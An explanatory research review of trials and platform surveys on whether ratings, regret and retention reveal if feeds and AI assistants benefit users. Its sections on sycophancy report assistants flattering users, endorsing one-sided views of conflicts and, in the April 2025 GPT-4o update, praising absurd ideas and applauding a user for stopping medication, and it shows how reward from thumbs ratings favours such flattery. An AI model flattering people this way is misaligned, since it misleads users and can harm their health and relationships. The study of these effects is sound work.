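The price drops between the first two rows because a platform is less useful when fewer friends are on it. It changes sign in the last row because, on average, students would demand money to give up the platform alone but would pay to have it removed from their campus. Among users, 60% on TikTok and 46% on Instagram put a negative value on having the platform on their campus.

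The numbers make sense if being the only one without TikTok is worse than either alternative. Suppose Dana has the average user's values, and a month in which nobody has TikTok is worth $0 to her. A month in which everyone has it, including her, is then worth −$24. She would want $55 to quit while everyone else stays, so a month in which everyone has it except her is worth −24 − 55 = −$79. She stays because −$24 is better than −$79, although she would be happiest if nobody had TikTok. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. People can be caught in it without having the self-control problems to which Allcott and colleagues attributed roughly one-third of social media use in *Digital Addiction*.

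Students may have doubted that a mass departure would happen. The researchers promised to carry it out if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university, and Instagram users put the chance of this at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform. The researchers also asked the same questions about navigation apps. Students still wanted money to give those apps up collectively, so they were not simply hostile to technology or confused by the questions.

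The policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) adds that 83% of students who did not use TikTok would pay something to have it removed from their campus for four weeks. Among users who wished a platform did not exist, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, which 76% gave for Instagram and 40% for TikTok. But only 33% of TikTok users said they would rather live in a world without it, far fewer than the 60% who put a negative value on having it on campus. Some may have wanted a shared four-week break rather than the end of TikTok. College students also live unusually close to their friends, so other adults may feel less pressure to stay on a platform. Some of the researchers have founded a company that organises collective breaks from social media, which gives them a commercial interest in the finding.

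Asking users whether they regret a session would miss this kind of harm. The platform makes Dana worse off, but she could not have made everyone else leave, and staying was her best option, so she has nothing to regret after any one session. The platform also harms people who stayed away, but they have no sessions for the company to ask about.

Training on users' regret could even make the trap worse. According to the brief, a company can increase demand by making life less pleasant for people without the product, as when TikTok hides comments from them or X hides the rest of a thread. If a feed learned to promote posts that everyone would be talking about the next day, its users might be glad they had seen them and feel less regret, but people who had not seen them would feel more left out. An assistant could create similar pressure if it made some students' essays so polished that their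 classmates felt they had to use it too.

Questions about reflective endorsement can cover such cases if they are about the right alternative. Dana could truthfully answer that she does not regret using TikTok and that she would prefer nobody to have it. The second answer is useful to a regulator or a university but does little to help train a feed, because no choice of video would give her what she wants.

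Older evidence also suggests that the arrival of a whole social network can be harmful. According to Allcott and colleagues, a study of Facebook's spread through American colleges in 2004 and 2005 estimated that it worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. That estimate includes students who never joined, whereas a deactivation trial measures only the effect on people who leave while their friends remain. But Facebook had no news feed when it first reached colleges, so the estimate may not apply to current platforms.

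### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Zhao and colleagues ran their trial between May and July 2026 with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses for AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

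Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD in the group that stopped using AI for two weeks, relative to the group that stopped for a day. Participants also met more people in person, felt they had more social support, and spent no less time working. Two weeks after the trial, when everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. Emotional state and general wellbeing did not change significantly at either point.

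The trial found no significant change in emotional state, but this is weak evidence that ChatGPT has no effect on it. At the follow-up, the estimated improvement was 0.076 SD, which is larger than the gain from leaving Facebook in 2020, but the trial was so small that chance could easily have produced it. The researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 SD. Because the trial was small, the 0.10 SD estimate for loneliness could also be well above or below the true figure.

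The researchers suspect that loneliness fell partly because people's social lives changed. When they asked the treatment group to describe any such changes, about 8% of those who answered said they had turned to other people for help or company they would have sought from AI, for instance by asking relatives for recipes. Overall, 42% described improvements, 42% noticed little or no change, and 9% said things had become worse or mixed. Suppose Dana asks an assistant how to make her mother's lentil soup and gets an excellent recipe. She will not regret the answer the next day or a month later, and she may never think of the phone call she would otherwise have made. If this happens often enough, she could become lonelier even though she would rate none of the replies badly.

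Dropout is a more serious problem in this trial than in the Facebook trials. In the treatment group, 86% completed the final survey of the two-week period, compared with 74% of the comparison group, probably because people who had stopped for two weeks had $80 at stake. If the extra dropouts from the comparison group were the people whose loneliness had fallen most, the treatment would look better than it was. By a rough calculation, they would need to have improved by more than 0.6 SD relative to the average to account for the whole 0.10 SD. That is unlikely, but a smaller difference could account for part of it. Only 442 people answered the follow-up survey, so the 0.16 SD is more vulnerable to this problem.

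Zhao and colleagues also departed from their preregistration, the plan they had published beforehand. They had planned to compare the groups' answers at the end of the trial, adjusting for answers at the start. Their main analysis instead used a model that included every survey wave and also adjusted for demographic characteristics. They report that an analysis closer to the original plan gave estimates of similar size and direction. The change is defensible because it uses more of the data, but the main result for loneliness (p = 0.028) is close enough to the usual threshold of 0.05 that such choices can affect whether it counts as statistically significant.

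Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People who need AI to do their jobs, or who talk to it every night because they have nobody else, would probably have refused. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who rely on AI for company, and they could well become lonelier without it.

### From a whole product to a single reply

A deactivation trial estimates the average effect of everything a product does. If Dana stops using an assistant for two weeks, she goes without perhaps a hundred replies. Some would have saved her an afternoon, one might have encouraged her to send an angry message, and several would have replaced a conversation with a friend. The trial combines the effects of all these replies into one number, so a developer could not use it to decide which replies to reward.

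The average also combines people who gained with people who lost. One participant in the 2018 trial said in an interview that she was less stressed and didn't miss Facebook at all. Another, who described himself as an introvert, felt cut off from people he liked. If equal numbers had gained and lost by the same amount, the average would have been zero even though the product affected everyone.

Developers can learn more about what causes an effect by changing one feature for randomly chosen users instead of removing the whole product. For example, they could give a random half of their users an assistant that sometimes suggests asking a friend, then compare the two groups' loneliness after a month. But one feature will usually have a much smaller effect than a whole product, and detecting an effect a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many people. Deactivation trials are more useful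 for checking a training signal than for supplying one. If a company halved the number of sessions people regretted, but people still benefited as much as before from leaving the product, its measure of regret would be missing most of the harm.

Such a check works only if people's answers are honest and unaffected by the trial itself. Participants know whether they have stopped, and some may report what they think the researchers want to hear (a demand effect). In the 2018 trial, 62% of participants thought that the researchers had no agenda or were unsure whether they had one. Those who suspected that the researchers wanted to make Facebook look bad reported much the same effects as everyone else. This makes it unlikely that participants were deliberately trying to please the researchers, but people may also feel better because they expect a break to help. Before the trial, two-thirds of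 participants already agreed that people who cut down on Facebook would soon find they didn't miss it. Having the comparison group stop briefly reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because people expect less from a day's break than from a month's.

Withdrawal could bias the results in the other direction. People who have just given up a habit may be restless or bored, which in a short trial could look like evidence that they need the product. The daily text messages in 2018 showed no sign of withdrawal, and the estimated gains were, if anything, largest in the first week. The final survey in 2020 covered only the previous four weeks, so it would have missed a bad first week.

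When people stopped using ChatGPT, some differences took time to appear. The gap between the groups in daily social contact widened over the two weeks, as one would expect if people gradually got used to asking each other for help. Participants who had stopped also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, but only at the follow-up, when they could use AI again. They may have regained skills or confidence during the break, or they may have been proud of sticking to it. A longer trial could help distinguish these explanations, since pride in two weeks without AI should fade sooner than a recovered skill.

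## Trials of AI advice with later follow-up

Deactivation trials measure how a whole product affects people. A developer who trains on ratings also needs to know whether people who approve of a conversation at the time still approve of it later, and whether they are better off. Researchers can study this by randomly assigning people to different assistants or topics, collecting ratings immediately, and asking more questions later.

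Six recent trials come close to this design. Two examined a single conversation. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) questioned people again two to three weeks later, while *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collected all their answers on the day of the conversation. The other four trials had people talk to an AI repeatedly. They did so for five days in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) and three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). The remaining two trials lasted four weeks and were reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) and *How AI and Human Behaviors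 Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and MIT.

| Trial | Participants | Groups compared | Last questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 UK adults | Advice on a personal problem; chat about a hobby | 2–3 weeks after the conversation |
| Cheng and colleagues (live chat) | 800 US adults | AI that sides with the user; AI that finds fault with her | Right after the conversation |
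| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 adults | AI with memory; AI with a profile of the user; AI with neither | End of five days' use |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 US adults | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI; no AI | End of three weeks' use |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | Warmer and colder versions of an AI | End of four weeks' use |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | Text or voice; personal, impersonal or free topics | End of four weeks' use |

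Most of the trials used OpenAI's GPT-4o, while Kirk and colleagues used Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Both are now old, and current assistants may flatter people more or less than these models did.

### One measure of regret

Only one of the six trials reports a measure of regret, and none reports whether people endorsed the advice on reflection. The other results are about mood, loneliness, intentions and satisfaction.

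Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had participants talk with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day about relationship topics such as setting boundaries. After the fifth session, participants rated how much they regretted the information they had shared and the decisions they had made during the study. People whose AI had a profile of them, drawn from an earlier survey, reported 0.13 SD more regret than people whose AI knew nothing about them. The difference was 0.08 SD for an AI that remembered earlier sessions. Chance could explain both differences. The researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

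This regret was largely about privacy. Someone might regret telling an AI about her marriage even if its advice was excellent, and after five days she could hardly know how the advice would turn out. Akbulut and colleagues mention reflective endorsement only as a design guide, suggesting that people should be able to find and delete anything they shared but no longer stand by.

Luettgau and colleagues came closest to asking people later how they judged the advice itself. Participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about a hobby. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the problem group said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The researchers also asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed the advice answered about one point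 higher on a five-point scale than people who had not. But this difference was almost the same in the problem group (1.00) and the hobby group (0.98), and the two groups' average answers were indistinguishable.

People therefore gave advice about a hobby as much credit as advice about a serious problem. They may have benefited equally from both, or people who follow advice may be more inclined to say it helped. The question was also worded as if everyone had followed the advice, so the answers of those who didn't are hard to interpret.

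Ratings from the day of the conversation predicted whether people acted on the advice better than whether they benefited from it. People who said they intended to follow the advice were more likely to do so, as were people who found it surprising. After the researchers controlled for these two answers, ratings of how safe or valuable the advice was did not detectably improve the prediction. People followed advice on weighty matters about as often as advice on trivial ones, and more than 60% acted on it even when the researchers classed the stakes as high or very high. Users who say they will follow an assistant's advice probably mean it, which makes it more important that the advice is good.

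### Wellbeing two weeks later

Luettgau and colleagues also combined ten questionnaires into a single wellbeing score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower, relative to where each group had started, than the control group, who had chatted about hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. They describe the early gap as a temporary reduction in wellbeing, but they also report that chatting about hobbies gave people a temporary lift, which explains at least part of the gap.

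The trial had no group that went without AI, so it cannot show whether both conversations helped a little. The hobby group also received advice, about 0.4 suggestions per exchange. The conversations lasted only 20 minutes, and a single talk with a good friend might also make no measurable difference on ten questionnaires two weeks later. The result is stronger evidence against assuming that advice helps people if they follow it, since three-quarters of people acted on the advice and were no better off on average than people who had talked about gardening or board games.

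Uptake and wellbeing rose together in one comparison. When the AI had personal information about participants, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't, and their wellbeing at follow-up was 0.05 higher. Even these participants did no better than the hobby group.

Anderson and colleagues cite this trial to argue that approval within a session misses later harms, including regret. Its wellbeing results support this argument, but no participants reported whether they regretted taking the advice.

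### How people rate flattering advice

In the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The researchers instructed a sycophantic version to treat the user's actions as justified and another version to treat them as unjustified. People who talked to the sycophantic version felt more in the right, by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.49 points.

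They also liked and trusted it more. The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which has the same title, reports that they rated its answers 0.46 points higher for quality and their likelihood of using it again 0.61 points higher. In their own words, they described it as objective or fair about as often as people who had talked to the critical version did. A company that read these ratings and comments would have seen no sign of a problem. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to trust and intended reuse after one chat, and the researchers did not check whether anyone used the AI again.

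Two features of the experiment make its results hard to interpret. The first is the comparison group, whose AI took the other person's side. Some of the difference may have come from people backing down when criticised rather than from flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a sycophantic AI against a neutral one with 1,099 people and found that, after one conversation, it did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes differ from willingness to apologise, so both results can be right, but they suggest that comparing against a critical AI made the effect look larger.

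The researchers also deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. In two further experiments, with 1,605 people, Cheng and colleagues used written cases in which online readers had already judged the user to be in the wrong. Flattery reduced willingness to make amends by more than a point in both, but these participants were only imagining themselves in the situation. To learn whether flattery harmed the people with real conflicts, someone would have to ask them a month later whether they had apologised and whether they were glad of what they did.

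The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closer to normal use. Participants had 12 conversations on topics chosen by the researchers, in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with a sycophantic AI consistently found the conversations more helpful, felt better after them and were readier to act on the advice than people with a neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD). They spent as much time with other people as before, and their emotional wellbeing was no different.

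The researchers suspect that people began to measure their friends against the AI. Those who used the neutral version felt better understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 for those who used the sycophantic version. The explanation is plausible and fits the statistics, but the researchers could not randomly assign people to feel understood. They also compared satisfaction between two AI groups, so the result does not show whether either group was less satisfied than people who used no AI.

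In another of their experiments, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. They often said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another style to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Reward models are usually trained on side-by-side choices like these, which here mainly reflected which AI made people feel understood.

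### Wanting, liking and benefit

Psychologists distinguish between liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, which is the urge to seek it out or keep going. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want a thing more while liking it less. Neither guarantees that the thing is good for them. Return visits mainly reflect wanting, and thumbs-up ratings mainly reflect liking, so a company could record both accurately and still know little about whether users benefit.

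Kirk and colleagues designed their trial to separate the three. They altered how warmly the AI behaved with a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. At each step, the model computes with

h′ = h + λv

where h is its normal internal activity, v is the vector for relationship-seeking and λ sets the strength. At λ = 1, the AI joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and took a personal interest in the user. At λ = −1, it was cold and formal. Five groups each used one strength every weekday for four weeks. This method gives finer control than written instructions, and users can't talk the model out of it.

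| Measure | Warmer versions minus colder ones | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging (0–100) | +7.4 | Advantage fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful (0–100) | +0.2 (could be chance) | Stable |
| Sadness when conversations end (0–100) | +6.0 | Rose |
| Feeling understood and connected (0–100) | +10.3 | Fell |
| Intention to seek AI companionship (0–100) | +5.8 | Measured at start and end |
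| Emotional health | 0.00 SD | Measured at start and end |

Ratings of how engaging the AI was fell by 0.17 points per session for the warmer versions and rose by 0.19 for the colder ones. The gap therefore narrowed by 0.36 points per session, or nearly 7 points over the trial. At that rate it would have disappeared after about 12 more sessions, although nobody tested this. The first day's ratings overstated the advantage of warmth, but the warmer versions were still rated more engaging at the end of the month.

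For the topic of conversation, early ratings did favour the option with the worse later outcome. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned half the participants to discuss personal and emotional matters and the rest to discuss politics. In the first session, participants rated the personal conversations 3.9 points more likeable and 2.6 points more engaging than the political ones. After four weeks, the emotional health of those who had discussed personal matters was 0.06 SD worse than that of those who had discussed politics. The effect is small, and a trial half the size would probably have missed it.

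The evidence that wanting grew is weaker. Sadness at the end of conversations rose mostly in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the AI, and people may feel sad about the end of anything they have done daily for a month. The researchers also sorted participants by changes in liking and wanting, and found that 23% wanted the AI more while liking it less. About a quarter would have shown this pattern if everyone's trends had been random noise. The comparison between groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a warmer AI instead of a colder one, about one additional person showed the pattern.

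The plausible range for the effect of warmth on emotional health is −0.05 to 0.05 SD, which excludes even a gain as small as the 0.06 SD that people got from leaving Facebook in 2020. Warmth also did not detectably improve loneliness or social connection. The comparison can inform how an AI should behave but not whether people should use one, because everyone in it was talking to an AI.

Participants did not rate the warmer versions as more helpful, and those versions did not do them more good. Companies might therefore do better to ask whether a reply was helpful and ignore whether people enjoyed it, although people in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues also rated the flattering AI as more helpful. Users may find it easier to discount friendliness than agreement, because an assistant that takes their side seems to have understood the problem.

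In the OpenAI and MIT trial by Fang and colleagues, people used a chatbot with an expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. At equal amounts of use, people with the expressive voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. A more engaging product can therefore be better for people at a given amount of use, but this comparison leaves out any effects of the extra time they spent because of the voice. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after accounting for how they had started. Because they chose how long to use it, heavy use may have caused these outcomes, or people already prone to them may have used it more.

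### Why some studies find relief from loneliness

Other results are more favourable to AI. Fang and colleagues cite several studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness, sometimes after brief use. In one of the best known, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching YouTube videos. Loneliness also fell slightly over the four weeks of the OpenAI and MIT trial, but it had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers note that holidays or the time of year could explain the change. Participants also socialised less by the end. In the ChatGPT deactivation trial, by contrast, loneliness fell among people who stopped using AI.

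These findings can all be true, because the studies measured outcomes at different times and compared AI with different things. Suppose Dana's loneliness one evening is 6 out of 10. If she sits alone, it stays at 6. If she talks to an AI, it drops to 4 but is back at 6 by morning. If she phones a friend, it drops to 4 and is still only 5 in the morning. Researchers who compare the AI with sitting alone will find a two-point benefit that evening and none by morning. If they compare it with phoning a friend, they will find no difference that evening, but the next morning her loneliness will be one point higher with the AI.

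Kirk and colleagues asked people how they felt immediately before and after each conversation. The warmer AI improved their mood by 2.5 points more on a 100-point scale, but this advantage shrank over the weeks and did not show up in their emotional health at the end of the study.

Temporary relief may still be worth having. A painkiller that wears off by morning still gives someone a night's sleep, and a questionnaire about the past two weeks could easily miss 20 better minutes each evening. Whether the relief is worthwhile depends on what the AI replaces. Someone with nobody to phone would otherwise be sitting alone, and the trials of the general population include too few such people to show how they would fare.

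### Comparing assistants and comparing replies

Most of these trials compare one assistant with another, whereas a reward model learns from ratings of individual replies. Ratings that mislead in a comparison of assistants can still help predict which of an assistant's replies people will later be glad of. Suppose people are later glad of half the advice from a flattering assistant and half the advice from a plain one, but at first rate the flattering advice 6 out of 7 on average and the plain advice 5. The ratings would favour the flattering assistant even though its advice is no better. Yet people might later be glad of 70% of the advice they had rated above each assistant's own average and only 30% of the rest.

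Training on these ratings would improve the advice somewhat, because good advice scores higher. It would also increase flattery, because flattery adds a point whether or not the advice is good. The ratings alone would not show how much of the gain in score came from better advice and how much from flattery.

To test whether people's first ratings of advice predict how they later judge it, researchers could ask people to rate a piece of advice, wait until they know how it turned out, and then ask whether they would want the same advice again. A study would need about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.1 between the two answers. Luettgau and colleagues had more than that, with 2,190 people completing both sessions of their study.

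## Ratings and surveys on deployed feeds and assistants

Companies that run feeds already survey far more people than any trial could recruit. They mostly ask about a single post or video moments after someone sees it, so the answers measure immediate approval. But answering "Was this post worth your time?" takes slightly more thought than clicking, and several platforms train on the answers.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works. The review grew out of a day-long workshop with 18 people, most of them from seven large platforms. Some of the evidence comes from leaked Facebook documents, and some from participants who described their employers' unpublished results. Several members of the team worked for LinkedIn or Pinterest.

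### From a few answers to everyone's feed

A platform first asks a small random sample of users about posts they have just seen. Facebook has asked whether a post was worth the person's time, and YouTube has asked people to rate videos on a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". The platform then trains a model to predict the answers from data about the post, the user and how people engaged with the post. It uses the model to estimate how every user would answer about every post, including the vast majority of users who are never asked. YouTube has confirmed that it trains such a model, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using such surveys.

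A small fraction of users produce most of the likes and comments on a platform, so a system trained on those learns mainly from the most active users. A survey of randomly selected users also includes the views of quieter users and is harder for organised groups to manipulate.

Finally, the platform adds the prediction to its ranking formula, which is usually a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(says it was worth her time)

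Each P is the predicted chance that this user will respond in that way to this post. Take two posts that might appear at the top of Dana's feed, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 5.

| | Chance of a click | Chance of a comment | Chance she says it was worth her time | Score if w₃ = 0 | Score if w₃ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A row about parking | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| A friend's travel diary | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

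The diary comes first only if w₃ is more than about 0.86. A platform can therefore truthfully say that it uses surveys while giving them too little weight to change what anyone sees.

The predictions are also rough. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's actual answers. Given two posts that Dana had rated differently, such a model would pick the one she preferred about 56% of the time. Some of that error comes from the answers themselves, since a person may answer the same question differently the second time. A weak prediction is still useful when there are many posts to choose from. If a platform picked the 10 posts with the best predicted answers out of 500, the actual answers for those 10 would average almost half a standard deviation above the rest. The gain is smaller in practice because the platform also ranks posts for engagement.

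Several platforms also found that the same model could be much less accurate on politics than on cats, or for some users than for others. They may need to collect extra answers where the model is least accurate.

Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. People rarely give anything but a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale, and "worth your time" is too low a bar to separate the good from the excellent, so YouTube used a scale made up mostly of superlatives. People also answer "Do you like this post?" differently from "Is this post good for the world?" Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the second question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial decision to demote something.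 The company learns little from a survey chosen this way because it has already made its decision.

### What the surveys change

Ranking by predicted survey answers seems to improve what people see. When Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. In 2022 it trained a model to predict dislikes, partly from clicks on the small X in the corner of a post. Using this model in the ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and reduced what Facebook called viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. Negative reactions can be informative even though Facebook users give them only about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

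It is less clear whether surveys keep people on a platform. Several companies at the workshop reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention (users continuing to come back), but that others did not. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on this. There is better evidence for quality scores, which a platform gives to a post or video regardless of who is viewing it.

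| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality scores from the ranking for a random group | Posts viewed rose by about 0.4% after a month | Activity was lower after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher after three months |
| YouTube ranked by watch time as well as clicks, not clicks alone | Clicks fell | Retention rose |

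Platforms usually test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. In all three cases, a company that relied on the early figures would have chosen the version that lost users or viewing time in the long run.

Changes to feeds have had little measurable effect on wellbeing. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically shift broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook began to favour "meaningful social interactions", such as comments between friends. It surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general wellbeing between people with the new ranking and a group that had kept the old one for six months. When Instagram hid the number of likes, 2% fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but their general wellbeing did not change.

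Reordering posts should have only a small effect, since it is a much milder intervention than giving up Facebook entirely, and people who did that for six weeks gained only 0.06 SD. An experiment needs about 78,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 SD, so only the largest platforms can run one. An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. For example, diet videos that are harmless to most viewers may be dangerous to someone with an eating disorder.

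These limits suggest asking about something narrower than wellbeing. One company at the workshop had reduced unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but found general wellbeing very hard to shift. Another recommended surveys about a whole session, as a compromise between asking about a single post and asking about a person's entire life.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Outside researchers can also ask people about the posts an algorithm selects for them. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets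 and asked participants about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Participants rated the algorithm's choices only slightly higher than the most recent tweets (0.06 SD), and for political tweets they rated the algorithm's choices lower (−0.18 SD). Yet the algorithm has a large effect on use. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than other users.

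In the posts the algorithm chose, participants judged that authors expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 SD). Reading these posts made participants angrier (0.27 SD) but also slightly happier (0.12 SD), so the algorithm seems to have selected for strong feelings of several kinds.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted, keeping the ten highest-rated of the roughly twenty tweets each participant had rated. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement-based feed. However, the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the other side. The simulated feed contained less hostility towards the participant's own side, but about as much towards her opponents. People can sincerely want to read insults about those they dislike, and a feed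 that shows them these insults might be bad for everyone else.

A small change avoided much of this problem. Many tweets had the same score, and the researchers had broken ties at random. When they broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed contained far less hostility and did not show people more tweets from their own side. This method follows every answer participants gave and applies another standard only where they had expressed no preference.

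The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement-based algorithm had selected half of them. Twitter could have drawn on thousands, perhaps including courteous tweets from the other side. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. More importantly, they answered within minutes of reading each tweet and never used the new feed. Someone who says yes to twenty tweets about an election may tire of the subject within days. Researchers can run longer tests without a platform's cooperation by asking volunteers to install an extension that reorders their feeds. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition run from UC Berkeley, set out to test alternative rankings this way on Facebook, X and Reddit.

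### Why coming back is weak evidence of benefit

The Facebook and YouTube experiments are a good argument for judging a product by retention. People click on rubbish, but some of them eventually get tired of it and leave, so a company that plans for the long term has a reason to remove it. Retention is also easy to measure, and it is harder to inflate with a misleading headline than clicks are. A product that nobody returns to can't do much good. Anwar and colleagues mention that Luis von Ahn, who created the language app Duolingo, openly gives up some educational value to keep people learning.

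Retention only shows that people came back, which they may do even for a product that is barely worth their time. If one feed gives Dana 10 units of value each evening and another gives her 1, but she would open either one every night, the two have the same retention. Retention can identify feeds so bad that people quit, but it is a poor measure of how good the others are. It also misses bad feeds that people return to from habit or because all their friends are there. A model of which return visits reflect lasting value has to separate them from visits made for these other reasons.

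Retention also doesn't measure what people give up to return. Anwar and colleagues note that Reed Hastings of Netflix counted sleep among the company's competitors. If Dana watches a series until two in the morning every night for a month, her retention is perfect, even if she spends every following day exhausted.

People often leave things as they are without approving of them. Internal documents from Meta show that only 0.72% of users hid the number of likes on their posts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left the numbers hidden when Meta hid them by default. Since changing the default raised the share almost fiftyfold, keeping an app is poor evidence that people are glad to have it.

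Retention can fall when an AI assistant benefits its users, because a person who learns from it how to handle quarrels needs it less the next time. It can also rise when people lose the ability to handle quarrels alone. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI at first made them more productive but gradually eroded their expertise. Doctors in that position would have good reason to keep using the system, so its maker would see high retention.

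Retention can distort surveys too, because companies use it to decide which surveys to keep. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish among the predictions in a ranking formula, the results used to decide whether to launch a change, and the figures used to judge the whole company, such as daily users. Suppose a team tries ten survey questions and keeps the three that raise daily users when the predicted answers are used in ranking. The team can then report that giving people what they say they value also brings them back. But it has discarded the seven questions on which the two goals conflicted, and some of those may have been the best measures of what people valued.

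### An update that users liked

The sycophantic update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model in April 2025 shows that several of these signals can agree and still be wrong. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later, after users posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and applauding someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI later acknowledged that users' thumbs ratings, which it had used to reward the model, can favour agreeable answers. It had some reason to use them, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

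A modest increase in the weight of such ratings can be enough for a flattering reply to outscore an honest one. In a hypothetical case, the main reward model gives an honest reply 7 and a flattering one 6, while a model trained on thumbs ratings gives them 5 and 9. If the thumbs ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest reply wins by 6.8 to 6.3, but at 30% the flattering reply wins by 6.9 to 6.4. The two replies tie at 20%. OpenAI has not said that its figures looked like this, and it made other changes at the same time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

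The model received good ratings before its launch, and *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that users who tried it had also been more likely to come back daily. OpenAI's expert testers had vague doubts about the model, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy to check them against. It has since said that it will treat problems like sycophancy as reasons to block a launch, even when other results look good.

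OpenAI had already published an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions in March 2025, combined with surveys that linked how people said they felt about ChatGPT to features of their conversations. But how people feel about a chatbot is not a reliable test either, because a flattering chatbot may well make them feel better about it.

In August 2025 OpenAI said it was trying to optimise less for time spent or clicks than for whether people left having done what they came to do. It would also look at whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. The first aim is a clear improvement on engagement, because an assistant would no longer get extra credit for spreading an answer over five replies. But Dana came for an angry message and left with one, so that conversation would count as a success. The second aim is retention, and the withdrawn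 model had apparently done well on that.

### Ratings of 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic has looked for harmful patterns in ordinary use of its assistant, Claude. Sharma and colleagues used Claude to screen and rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "situational disempowerment", which they define as the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so Claude mostly rated the potential for each kind of harm, from none to severe. Anthropic's summary of the research gives the rates of severe cases.

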